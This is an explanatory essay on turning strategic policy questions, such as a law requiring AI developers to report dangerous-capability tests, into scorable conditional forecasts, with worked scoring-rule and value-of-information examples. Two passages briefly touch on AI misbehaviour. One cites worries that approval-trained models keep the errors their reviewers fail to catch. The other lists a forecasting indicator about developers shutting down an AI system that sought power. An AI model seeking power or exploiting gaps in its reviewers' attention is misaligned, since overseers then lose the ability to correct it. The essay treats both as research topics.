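# Turning Strategic Questions into Conditional Forecasts and Decision Markets

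## Why is strategic advice hard to score?

Strategic advice concerns which long-term course to take, such as which policy a government should adopt or which research a foundation should fund. Organisations pay a great deal for it but seldom find out whether it was good. A weather forecaster can check yesterday's forecast every morning, but an adviser who recommends a law may wait twenty years for its effects. Even then, nobody can see what would have happened without the law.

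Researchers in forecasting, economics and AI have worked on a partial remedy. They turn a recommendation into predictions about events that people can check later, collect probabilities for those events, and score the probabilities once the results are known. Some would also use decision markets, in which people bet on how each option would turn out and the prices inform the choice.

### An example: reporting dangerous capabilities

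The largest AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Should a government require these developers to report the results to it, leave reporting voluntary, or do nothing? Under the voluntary option, an agency sets up a reporting channel and a standard form, and developers decide whether to use them. If the government does nothing, there is no channel, and developers publish what they like.

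California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A June 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, covered in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), comes close to the mandatory option. By December, Congress had three broader proposals before it. All three would set up a new regulator and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

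Supporters of disclosure start from what GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls an evidence dilemma: governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later policy can use. Opponents worry about what a country loses by regulating first. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026 because he said a law in Britain alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. Testing demands more than reporting, but a critic could make the same objection to reporting. Not all developers oppose regulation. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc's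 *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

Suppose an adviser, human or machine, studies all this and recommends requiring reporting. Nobody can mark that advice right or wrong, because it doesn't name an event that may or may not happen. Adding one would solve only part of the problem.

### Why the answer cannot be marked

The benefit that matters most to many supporters, a lower risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, would take decades to appear, if it appeared at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a paper on business strategy, lists delayed and noisy feedback among the reasons strategic decisions are hard. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* that a good research record is only weak evidence of good strategic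 judgement. Nanda notes that some researchers do well where experiments give quick feedback, but form bad views on strategy and keep them because the evidence never becomes strong enough to change their minds.

Waiting would not settle the matter either, because the government makes this choice once. Suppose the adviser was unusually precise and put the chance of a major AI disaster within ten years at 10% without the rule and 5% with it. The government adopts the rule, and ten years pass without a disaster. That outcome had a 95% chance if the adviser was right and a 90% chance if the rule does nothing. A reader who began undecided between those two views should now think there is about a 51% chance that the adviser was right. A disaster would be stronger evidence, but would still leave a one-in-three chance that the adviser was right.

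Some thinkers, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, have doubted that one-off events have probabilities (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Bayesians usually reply that a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so a person can assign one to a unique event. A scorer can then judge many of these probabilities together, even when the events are all different.

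The rule's effect is also hard to measure, because no one can observe the same country at the same time without the rule. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give this as part of the reason forecasting contests have played a small role in policy debates. People can rarely settle what a policy caused, so they can't say afterwards whose estimate was accurate. Advisers can also excuse their wrong predictions. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe two common excuses, that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. A critic who predicted that AI companies would leave the country can say that they nearly left, or that they soon will.

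Vague wording makes strategic advice even harder to score. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He was surprised to learn that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls asking the other board members, who had agreed on the phrase, what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

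Kent's solution was a table that matched words to numbers. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6. Colleagues he called "the poets" resisted, and one accused Kent's side of giving language a bogus precision. That is a fair worry about any single number, but a long run of numbers can be compared with outcomes to test whether the precision is justified.

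Public commentary is also hard to score. Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, quotes the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers: "The risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets." A panel of readers translated this into a probability range of 70% to 99%, centred on 85%. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave the same claim 72%. The two estimates can now be compared, but the quoted sentence names no country or date, so someone has to supply both before either estimate can be scored.

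### Marking the predictions behind the advice

The proposal is to score the expectations behind a recommendation rather than the recommendation itself. Anyone who recommends requiring reporting believes that some things will go differently if the government does so, and anyone who objects believes something else. The two sides write those expectations down as events, with dates and rules for deciding what happened (the resolution criteria). Supporters and critics then both put a probability on every event, including the ones the other side picked. Tetlock and Mellers's group expects this to change how people argue, because a camp whose probabilities are repeatedly less accurate will come under more pressure each round to admit its mistakes or trivialise them.

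Scoring of this kind separates good forecasters from bad ones on short-range questions. The US intelligence community ran a tournament from 2011 to 2013 in which five research programmes forecast more than 200 geopolitical events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams each year. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but Tetlock and colleagues, reporting on their own project, found no such decline from one year to the next.

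But forecasters in contests like that mostly predicted where trends were heading. Karger and colleagues object that few contests had them predict how a trend would change if a government adopted one policy instead of another, which is what a policymaker needs to know. It is hard to pose such questions in a way that still allows the answers to be scored.

AI makes this problem more urgent. Models can write strategy papers much faster than committees can read them, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about AI systems doing safety research that involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is a strategic question.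 Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Models that share training data and weights also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten AI advisers that agree may be little more reliable than one.

Their paper argues from theory and scattered examples, and it is about safety research rather than policy. Its reasoning still seems to apply to policy advice, which also has few clear criteria for judging it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about AI research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. Forecasts that resolve would provide an experimental kind of check on at least some strategic advice.

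### How to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a US federal law requiring the largest AI developers to report dangerous-capability results will be in force on 1 January 2029. The question will have a definite answer, but neither answer would prove her wrong, because 70% allows for both. Over many questions, though, we can check her calibration, which means checking whether about 70% of the events to which she gave 70% happened.

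A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If two out of ten questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster says 50% on four questions, including the two that turn out yes, and 0% on the other six. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful. A good score has to reward her for separating the likelier questions from the rest.

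The Brier score does. It is the squared distance between the forecast and the result: (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the ten-question example the first forecaster averages 0.16 and the second 0.10. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better. The two rules treat overconfidence very differently, as these penalties show (with natural logarithms):

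| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if yes | Log, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose pay equals the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports these beliefs, her expected pay is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it is 0.70, so she can expect to earn more by exaggerating.

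The Brier score penalizes her for exaggerating. If she believes the probability of sun is q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. John McCarthy first stated the general principle clearly in 1956.

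Counting how often a forecaster lands on the right side of 50% is a weaker test. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this measure as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't expect to score better by misreporting their beliefs, but someone who believes 70% would score the same by saying 51% or 99%. The Good Judgment Project's best methods were on the right side in 86.2% of daily forecasts, but the tournament's official measure was the Brier score.

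The choice between proper rules also matters, since they can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders however much data comes in, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Suppose 95 out of 100 events happen, and one forecaster said 99.9% for all of them while another said 85%. The first has the better Brier score (0.050 to 0.058, where lower is better), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.25 to 0.35), because that rule heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. The difference is substantial for questions about rare disasters, where a forecaster may say 0.1% and the true probability may be 5%.

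### Prices and conditional forecasts

A prediction market estimates an event's probability by letting people trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 62 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to make 8 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the event is less than 62% likely sell. If buying and selling balance at 62 cents, the traders' joint estimate is roughly 62%. It is only rough because fees, low trading volume and money tied up for years can all keep the price from matching what traders believe.

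Scores and prices can help a government decide what to do only if the forecasts behind them depend on its choice. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if something else happens. Our forecaster might put the chance of a serious AI incident by the end of 2030 at 4% if the government requires reporting, 6% if it leaves reporting voluntary and 7% if it does nothing. If she thinks the chances of these choices are 40%, 35% and 25%, her overall figure for an incident should be about 5.5%.

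People often find that their direct estimate of an outcome's probability differs from the one their conditional forecasts imply. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes an expert who starts with 10% for some outcome and arrives at 13% after working through the conditional forecasts. The exercise also helps two people who disagree find out whether they differ about what the government will do or about what would follow.

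Once the government has chosen, a scorer can score only one of the three conditional forecasts and must void the other two. The gap between 4% and 7% also may not reflect the rule's effect, since a government may be more likely to demand reports when models already look dangerous.

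## How is a strategic question turned into forecasts that resolve?

In the reporting example, whose figures are invented, the forecaster puts the chance of a serious AI incident at 4% with required reporting, 6% with voluntary reporting, and 7% with neither. Before the government can use these figures to choose a policy, someone has to decide what the government wants, define "serious incident" and "requires reporting", and weigh a lower risk against the rule's drawbacks. Published methods for doing this differ in detail but share most of their steps, which the reporting rule can illustrate.

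### From an objective to a list of questions

Analysts begin by defining the objective, since nobody can measure "good AI policy". Suppose the government wants to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe without losing the country's lead in AI. That objective includes both the benefit that a policy's supporters expect and a harm that its critics fear, so neither side can win the argument by ignoring the other's concern.

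Next come the options, worded so that exactly one will turn out to be true. On 1 January 2028, one of these will hold:

- **Require:** a federal law in force obliges the developers on a fixed list to report dangerous-capability results.
- **Voluntary:** no such law is in force, but a federal agency has a reporting channel open.
- **Nothing:** there is neither a law nor a channel.

The wording also has to cover awkward cases. For example, the law does not count as in force if a court has suspended it on that date.

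The analysts then choose outcomes and dates. A catastrophe may be decades away, so they pick a smaller event that should become more likely as the danger grows, in this case a serious AI incident in the United States by the end of 2030. To measure who leads in AI, they pick a public ranking of models and ask whether US companies will hold fewer than five of its top ten places on 31 December 2030. Both outcomes are proxies, and a critic could reasonably reject either.

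Each outcome needs one conditional question per option. One of the six is, "If a reporting law is in force on 1 January 2028, will a serious AI incident occur in the United States between then and 31 December 2030?" The other two incident questions differ only in the condition, so that any difference between the answers comes from the options, not the wording.

These questions will not resolve until 2031, but an intermediate question can show sooner whether the policy is working as its supporters expect. The supporters think reporting helps because the agency learns about dangerous models in time to act, which requires developers to report fully. The analysts therefore add the question "Will every developer on the list disclose test results, to the agency or the public, for every frontier model it releases in 2028?" The answer should be known in early 2029.

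Finally, someone writes the resolution criteria. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, recommend a "clairvoyance test", under which a clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. "Serious AI incident" also fails, and a first attempt at fixing it might count any event that kills at least 100 people or does $10 billion of damage, if a federal agency attributes it to a frontier model.

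A clairvoyant could answer that version, but requiring developers to file reports could raise the number of recorded incidents while lowering the number of real ones, because an agency that receives the reports will find it easier to trace a disaster to a model. The analysts can reduce this problem by naming a panel in advance to investigate every event of that size, whichever option the government takes. They also have to set a deadline for the panel's findings and say how the question resolves if the panel never reports.

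### From the answers to a recommendation

The forecaster can build up her 4% from the intermediate question. She thinks that if the law is in force, there is an 80% chance of full disclosure. She puts the chance of an incident at 3.5% with full disclosure and 6% without it. The law of total probability weights each of these by how likely it is:

0.80 × 3.5% + 0.20 × 6% = 4%

The same calculation for the other options gives 6% and 7%. She also estimates the chance that the country loses its lead.

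| | Require | Voluntary | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure in 2028 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Incident, if full disclosure | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Incident, if not | 6% | 7% | 7.5% |
| Incident, overall | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Country loses its lead | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Expected loss | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

The last row also depends on how bad each outcome would be, which the government judges, not the forecaster. In this example, the government counts a serious incident as a loss of 100 and losing the lead as a loss of 10. The expected loss from requiring reports is then 0.04 × 100 + 0.30 × 10 = 7.0. This is the lowest expected loss of the three options, so the recommendation is to require reporting.

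Compared with the voluntary option, the law raises the chance of losing the lead by 8 percentage points, which lowers its expected value by 0.8. To make up for that, the law must reduce the chance of an incident by at least 0.8 percentage points. The forecaster expects a reduction of 2 points.

Most of her estimates could change a lot before the voluntary option matched the law. The chance of full disclosure under the law could fall from 80% to 32%, or the chance of losing the lead under it could rise from 30% to 42%. The recommendation is most sensitive to the 3.5% chance of an incident when the law is in force and developers disclose everything. If that figure were 5%, the two options would tie. An adviser with a month to spare should therefore spend more of it studying whether disclosure prevents incidents than whether companies will comply. The effect of disclosure is also harder to check,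 because three years in one country can't show whether a risk was 3.5% or 5%.

The choice also depends on the government's values. If it considered losing the lead more than a quarter as bad as a serious incident, the voluntary option would be better than the law, even with the same probabilities. Two advisers who agree on every forecast could therefore recommend different policies because they weigh the outcomes differently. The calculation also assumes that the policy causes the differences between the columns, which may not be true.

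### Clusters of small questions

One intermediate question may be enough for a reporting rule, but it would reveal very little about how far China will threaten US interests in the coming decades. Scoblic and Tetlock say that the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, and that nobody can define "threat" or "interest" precisely enough for a forecast. They suggest starting with scenarios (detailed stories about how the future might go), then writing a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would make one scenario or another look more likely.

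Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050 from RAND, a US research organisation. Signs of a "Triumphant China" might include control of a disputed island by the end of 2020, economic growth above 10% in 2023, and a Chinese state broadcaster drawing a larger audience in Africa than Voice of America. If forecasters raised the chance of China taking the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know, but that change alone should not decide the larger debate. If the forecasts for all the signs moved the same way, the government might need to rethink its strategy. It could do so before any of the events happened, because the probabilities can move earlier.

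Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be diverse, so that one unimportant event doesn't mislead everyone. They don't give a formula for how much a cluster should change anyone's view of 2050.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version in a forecasting project called Foretell. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) divides the work into scenarios three to seven years away, "predictors" that would signal movement towards them, and "metrics" that forecasters can predict over three to 18 months. One scenario for 2025 combined rising tension between the United States and China with a booming AI industry. Rising tension was a predictor, and its metrics were trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

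In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain how Foretell combined the answers. For each metric, they extended the historical trend and measured how far the crowd's forecast departed from it. The crowd expected trade between the two countries to reach $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the trend. They divided that gap by the width of the trend's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a departure of 0.9. The other three metrics scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for rising tension was 0.6. If trade counted for half the total and the flights for a tenth, the average would be 0.8.

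That is a reasonable way to spot surprises, but 0.6 is not a probability. Page and colleagues chose not to combine the predictors into a single score for each scenario, because doing so would magnify any mistakes in choosing and weighting them. For example, the remote-work predictor departed from its trend by 5.2, far more than any other, but it rested on a single metric (remote jobs for software engineers) in the first year of a pandemic. The metrics in this example also weren't conditional on policy, so they could help a government see which future was coming, but not how a particular export control would change it.

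Foretell joined a larger programme called INFER in January 2022, according to CSET, and INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative has now closed, and RAND lists 409 published questions in its archive, 298 of them scored. RAND has also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on a similar method. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, adds a step that Foretell's procedure lacked. When a question resolves in a surprising way, the analysts review whether they broke the scenario down correctly.

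Analysts can also start from a person instead of a scenario. An expert names an event that would change her mind about the large question, gives its probability, and says what she would think if it happened and if it didn't. She repeats this for other events until she has a branching diagram of her beliefs. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends having two people who disagree put probabilities on each other's diagrams, because they may break the question down differently. For example, a supporter of the reporting law might build her diagram around disclosure, while a critic who thinks disclosure hardly matters might build his around where companies choose to train their models. Using only her diagram would leave out his main reason for objecting.

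### When the wording and the question part ways

Precise criteria settle arguments about what happened, but the question they define sometimes differs from the one people had in mind. In January 2026 US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that killed 75 people. President Trump said the United States would "run" the country. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. As Quartz reported, Polymarket ruled that the raid was not an invasion, because the contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The price of the invasion contract fell below 5%, and some traders accused the company of redefining words after the fact.

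The ruling is defensible on the wording. But the market would have badly served a company with staff in Caracas that used it to judge the risk of American military action, even if every trader had priced the contract correctly. The criteria also depended on the US government's intent, which outsiders can only infer. A question about whether US troops would conduct a ground operation on Venezuelan territory would have been easier to settle and closer to what the company needed to know.

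Another dispute followed within weeks. Traders on Kalshi, a rival market, had bet that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. US-Israeli strikes killed him the day before the deadline. According to CP24's *Kalshi sued over ouster of Iran leader prediction market* (2026), traders sued Kalshi for failing to pay out $54 million.

Formal disputes like these are rare. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found them in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. But two-fifths of all the markets took their answers from sports officials, and only 0.15% of these ended in dispute, compared with 1.01% of markets with no identifiable source for the answer. Among markets matched on subject, launch date and type of source, each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Question writers therefore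 face a trade-off, because closing a loophole usually means adding a clause, which can make the rules harder to read. The figures also exclude questions that resolve without dispute but measure the wrong thing, as the first definition of an AI incident would have done.

### Questions written by AI

A single strategy can need dozens of questions, and careful wording takes time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does most of this work with AI agents that search the web. It starts with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, because language models tend to repeat themselves when they invent topics. One agent reads each text and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another adds resolution criteria. Other agents then judge whether each question is worth asking, whether it is ambiguous,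 and whether an agent will be able to find the answer. The system keeps only questions with top marks on all three and removes duplicates, which reduced 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro look up the answers to their questions, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to settle disagreements. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that three should have been voided and that the system had resolved four wrongly. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has voided about 8%.

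In a separate check, expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions before they resolved and accepted only 75%. They thought 17% were trivial or uninteresting and 8% were too flawed to resolve properly. That 8% is twice the share that the later check suggests.

The system had the most trouble with events that nobody would report. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular executive orders. The Gemini agents found no news of it and wrongly concluded that it hadn't happened. The disclosure question in the reporting example would be hard for the same reason, since a missing test report on one minor model would probably not make the news.

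Bosse and colleagues also tested whether breaking a question into subquestions improves the forecast. They took 500 of their questions and had an agent write three to five subquestions for each. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the original question. Gemini's Brier score was 0.132 with the subquestions and 0.141 without them (lower is better). When the 500 questions were repeatedly resampled, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

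That result is encouraging but not conclusive. Some of the gain could have come from fresher news, since the agents researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, or from doing more research overall. The improvement came entirely from better calibration. With subquestions, Gemini was slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The original questions all resolved within about three months, so the experiment can't show whether the method helps with outcomes decades away.

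Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the tournament-winning project of the same name, was unimpressed by the forecasting questions that language models wrote. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, describes giving four models a detailed prompt for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT's questions leaned towards action by the United Nations, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. Gemini's required casualty counts exact to the last soldier and positions exact to the kilometre, though no such data exist. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without specifying how to measure them. Some of Grok's questions could be resolved only long after the fighting had ended, too late to help policymakers.

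Adler writes forecasting questions for a living, as the article acknowledges, and doesn't count how many questions were bad. The test also covered first drafts, whereas Bosse and colleagues discarded almost nine drafts out of ten. The two findings are compatible because language models can write many poor questions and still be useful if something reliable filters them. Good Judgment itself now uses AI to generate questions but keeps humans involved in client work, according to its *Not So Fast*.

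Adler's complaint about usefulness is harder to address with a filter. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions that would test AI forecasters, and they list relevance to decisions as a secondary quality. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports some evidence that models can write informative intermediate questions. In a very small contest at a 2023 forecasting conference, people judged questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative on average than those written by other participants.

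Bosse and colleagues suggest that the most promising extension may be to questions about what would happen if a government enacted a policy. A few of their questions are already conditional, including one on whether states would pay to keep national parks open during a federal shutdown. The reporting rule would require more of a system, which would have to write matching questions for all three options and account for the extra incidents an agency will record when it has more information.

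## Which early indicators say something about long-run outcomes?

Two years before the incident questions resolve, the analysts in the reporting example will know whether developers disclosed their test results. That may be decades before anyone can tell whether the law helped to prevent a catastrophe. The early answer is useful only if it helps them predict the later ones. People who write about strategy propose many such indicators, from AI companies' revenue to the opinions of young researchers, and usually defend them by argument alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has tried to quantify how informative they are.

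### How much an answer should move a forecast

The Institute's measure is the value of information (VOI). A forecaster gives her probability for the ultimate question, U, and for an indicator, c. She also says what she would think about U if c happened and if it didn't. VOI is the average size of the change in her forecast, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

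KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. When a forecast on a yes-or-no question moves from q to p, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Under the logarithmic score, KL is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect if she believes p but keeps reporting q. VOI is therefore how much she expects learning the indicator's result to improve her score on the ultimate question.

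Suppose a forecaster puts a catastrophe, U, at 10% and an indicator at 20%. She will raise her forecast of U to 30% if the indicator happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. The divergences of these two forecasts from her original 10% are 0.154 and 0.017, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044. She can compare this with the maximum, the value of learning whether U happens, which is the entropy of U, −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325. The indicator provides 0.044/0.325, or about 13.6% of the maximum.

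An event scores high only if it is both reasonably likely and revealing. If the same forecaster thought an event would raise her forecast from 10% to 60%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening, the event would score 2.4%.

The disclosure question does even worse. With the law in force, the forecaster in the reporting example gives full disclosure an 80% probability. Her estimate of the chance of a serious incident is 4%, which would fall to 3.5% with full disclosure and rise to 6% without it. The question scores 0.7% of the maximum, even though the outcome is only two years further off.

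An indicator with a low score can still be useful, because even a small change in a forecast can reverse a close decision. Nor does a high score guarantee usefulness, since an easy decision can stay the same after a large change. The Institute's version of "value of information" measures only the change in belief. In decision theory, the term usually means how much better a choice someone can expect to make after learning a fact.

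### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find indicators worth rating. Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100. In an hour-long interview, each person built a branching diagram of their beliefs, called a conditional tree. They chose events that were at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise the risk, then did the same for later dates.

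A separate team turned the answers into 75 questions. One expert had worried that AI could deprive large numbers of people of control over their own lives in some area of administration. The team listed five ways this could happen, any of which would count. One was AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then supplied the ratings. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and about 20 minutes on each one that passed this first round. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but this could be chance because there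 were so few questions and raters (p = .10).

These were the superforecasters' five best indicators, with the concerned experts' scores for comparison:

| Indicator | Date | Superforecasters' probability | Their score (% of maximum) | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked |
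| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that a pathogen able to threaten extinction is feasible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |

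The best platform question, on whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

All these numbers are small. Learning whether AI had killed a million people, and how the world had responded, would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by about 6% on average. But a score of 5% can still reflect a noticeable change in a forecast. Someone who starts at 25% would produce roughly that score if her forecast would fall to 6.2% if a one-in-five event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

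The averages also come from very few people. One superforecaster gave the second indicator in the table a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The indicator's score from that person's figures is 25%, while the other seven scores must have averaged about 0.5%, which is not far above the best platform question. Without that rating, the interview questions would still be about six times as informative as the platforms'. But the order within the table means very little, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

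The comparison also favoured the interviews. The question writers adjusted thresholds to raise the VOI, and the eight raters had helped pick the finalists in the one-minute round. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms choose questions that people enjoy or care about for their own sake. The finding supports the modest conclusion that people who look for informative questions find better ones than people who look for something else.

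Different groups find different indicators informative. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each rated a few of the same questions, and found those for 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum on average, against 0.63%). The question they rated most informative, at 14.7%, was whether there would still be no AI system by 2070 that was both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. If there were none, the experts would on average raise their estimate of extinction risk by half. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, possibly because they assumed that there would then be no general AI at all. The experts' ratings are discouraging for anyone hoping for a warning this decade, because the experts would learn least from the questions that resolve by then.

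Several indicators together can be more informative than one. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk under all sixteen combinations of four leading indicators. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. This supports Scoblic and Tetlock's preference for clusters of questions. But forecasters have to estimate every combination separately, because indicators overlap and their scores can't simply be added.

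### Indicators that would narrow a disagreement

If one adviser warns of catastrophe and another dismisses the risk, a government may care more about which indicators would bring the two closer together than about which would change either one's mind. The Institute measures this with the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they can expect once the indicator resolves. The formula uses KL divergences, but percentage points are enough to show the idea.

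Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. The expert thinks an indicator is 60% likely, and would move to 28% if it happened and 8% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks it is 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap would then be 22.5 points if the indicator happened and 7.5 if it didn't. The formula weights these gaps using a compromise between their two probabilities for the indicator (the geometric mean of the odds), which here is 29%. The expected gap is about 12 points, down from 19, which would make this a very good indicator.

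Two people can expect an early indicator to narrow their disagreement about a long-run outcome only if they also disagree about how likely the indicator is. By the law of total probability, each person's current forecast is an average of the forecasts she would hold if the indicator did or didn't occur, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If both people used the same weights, the average gap between their later forecasts could not be smaller than the gap today. The same is true when KL divergence measures the disagreement. So advisers who expect the same things from the next five years can't expect those years to bring their forecasts for 2100 closer together, however far apart they are now.

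This helps to explain a disappointing result from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the 2023 project, which involved 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The participants discussed the evidence, summarised each other's arguments quite well and searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would shift their views on an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

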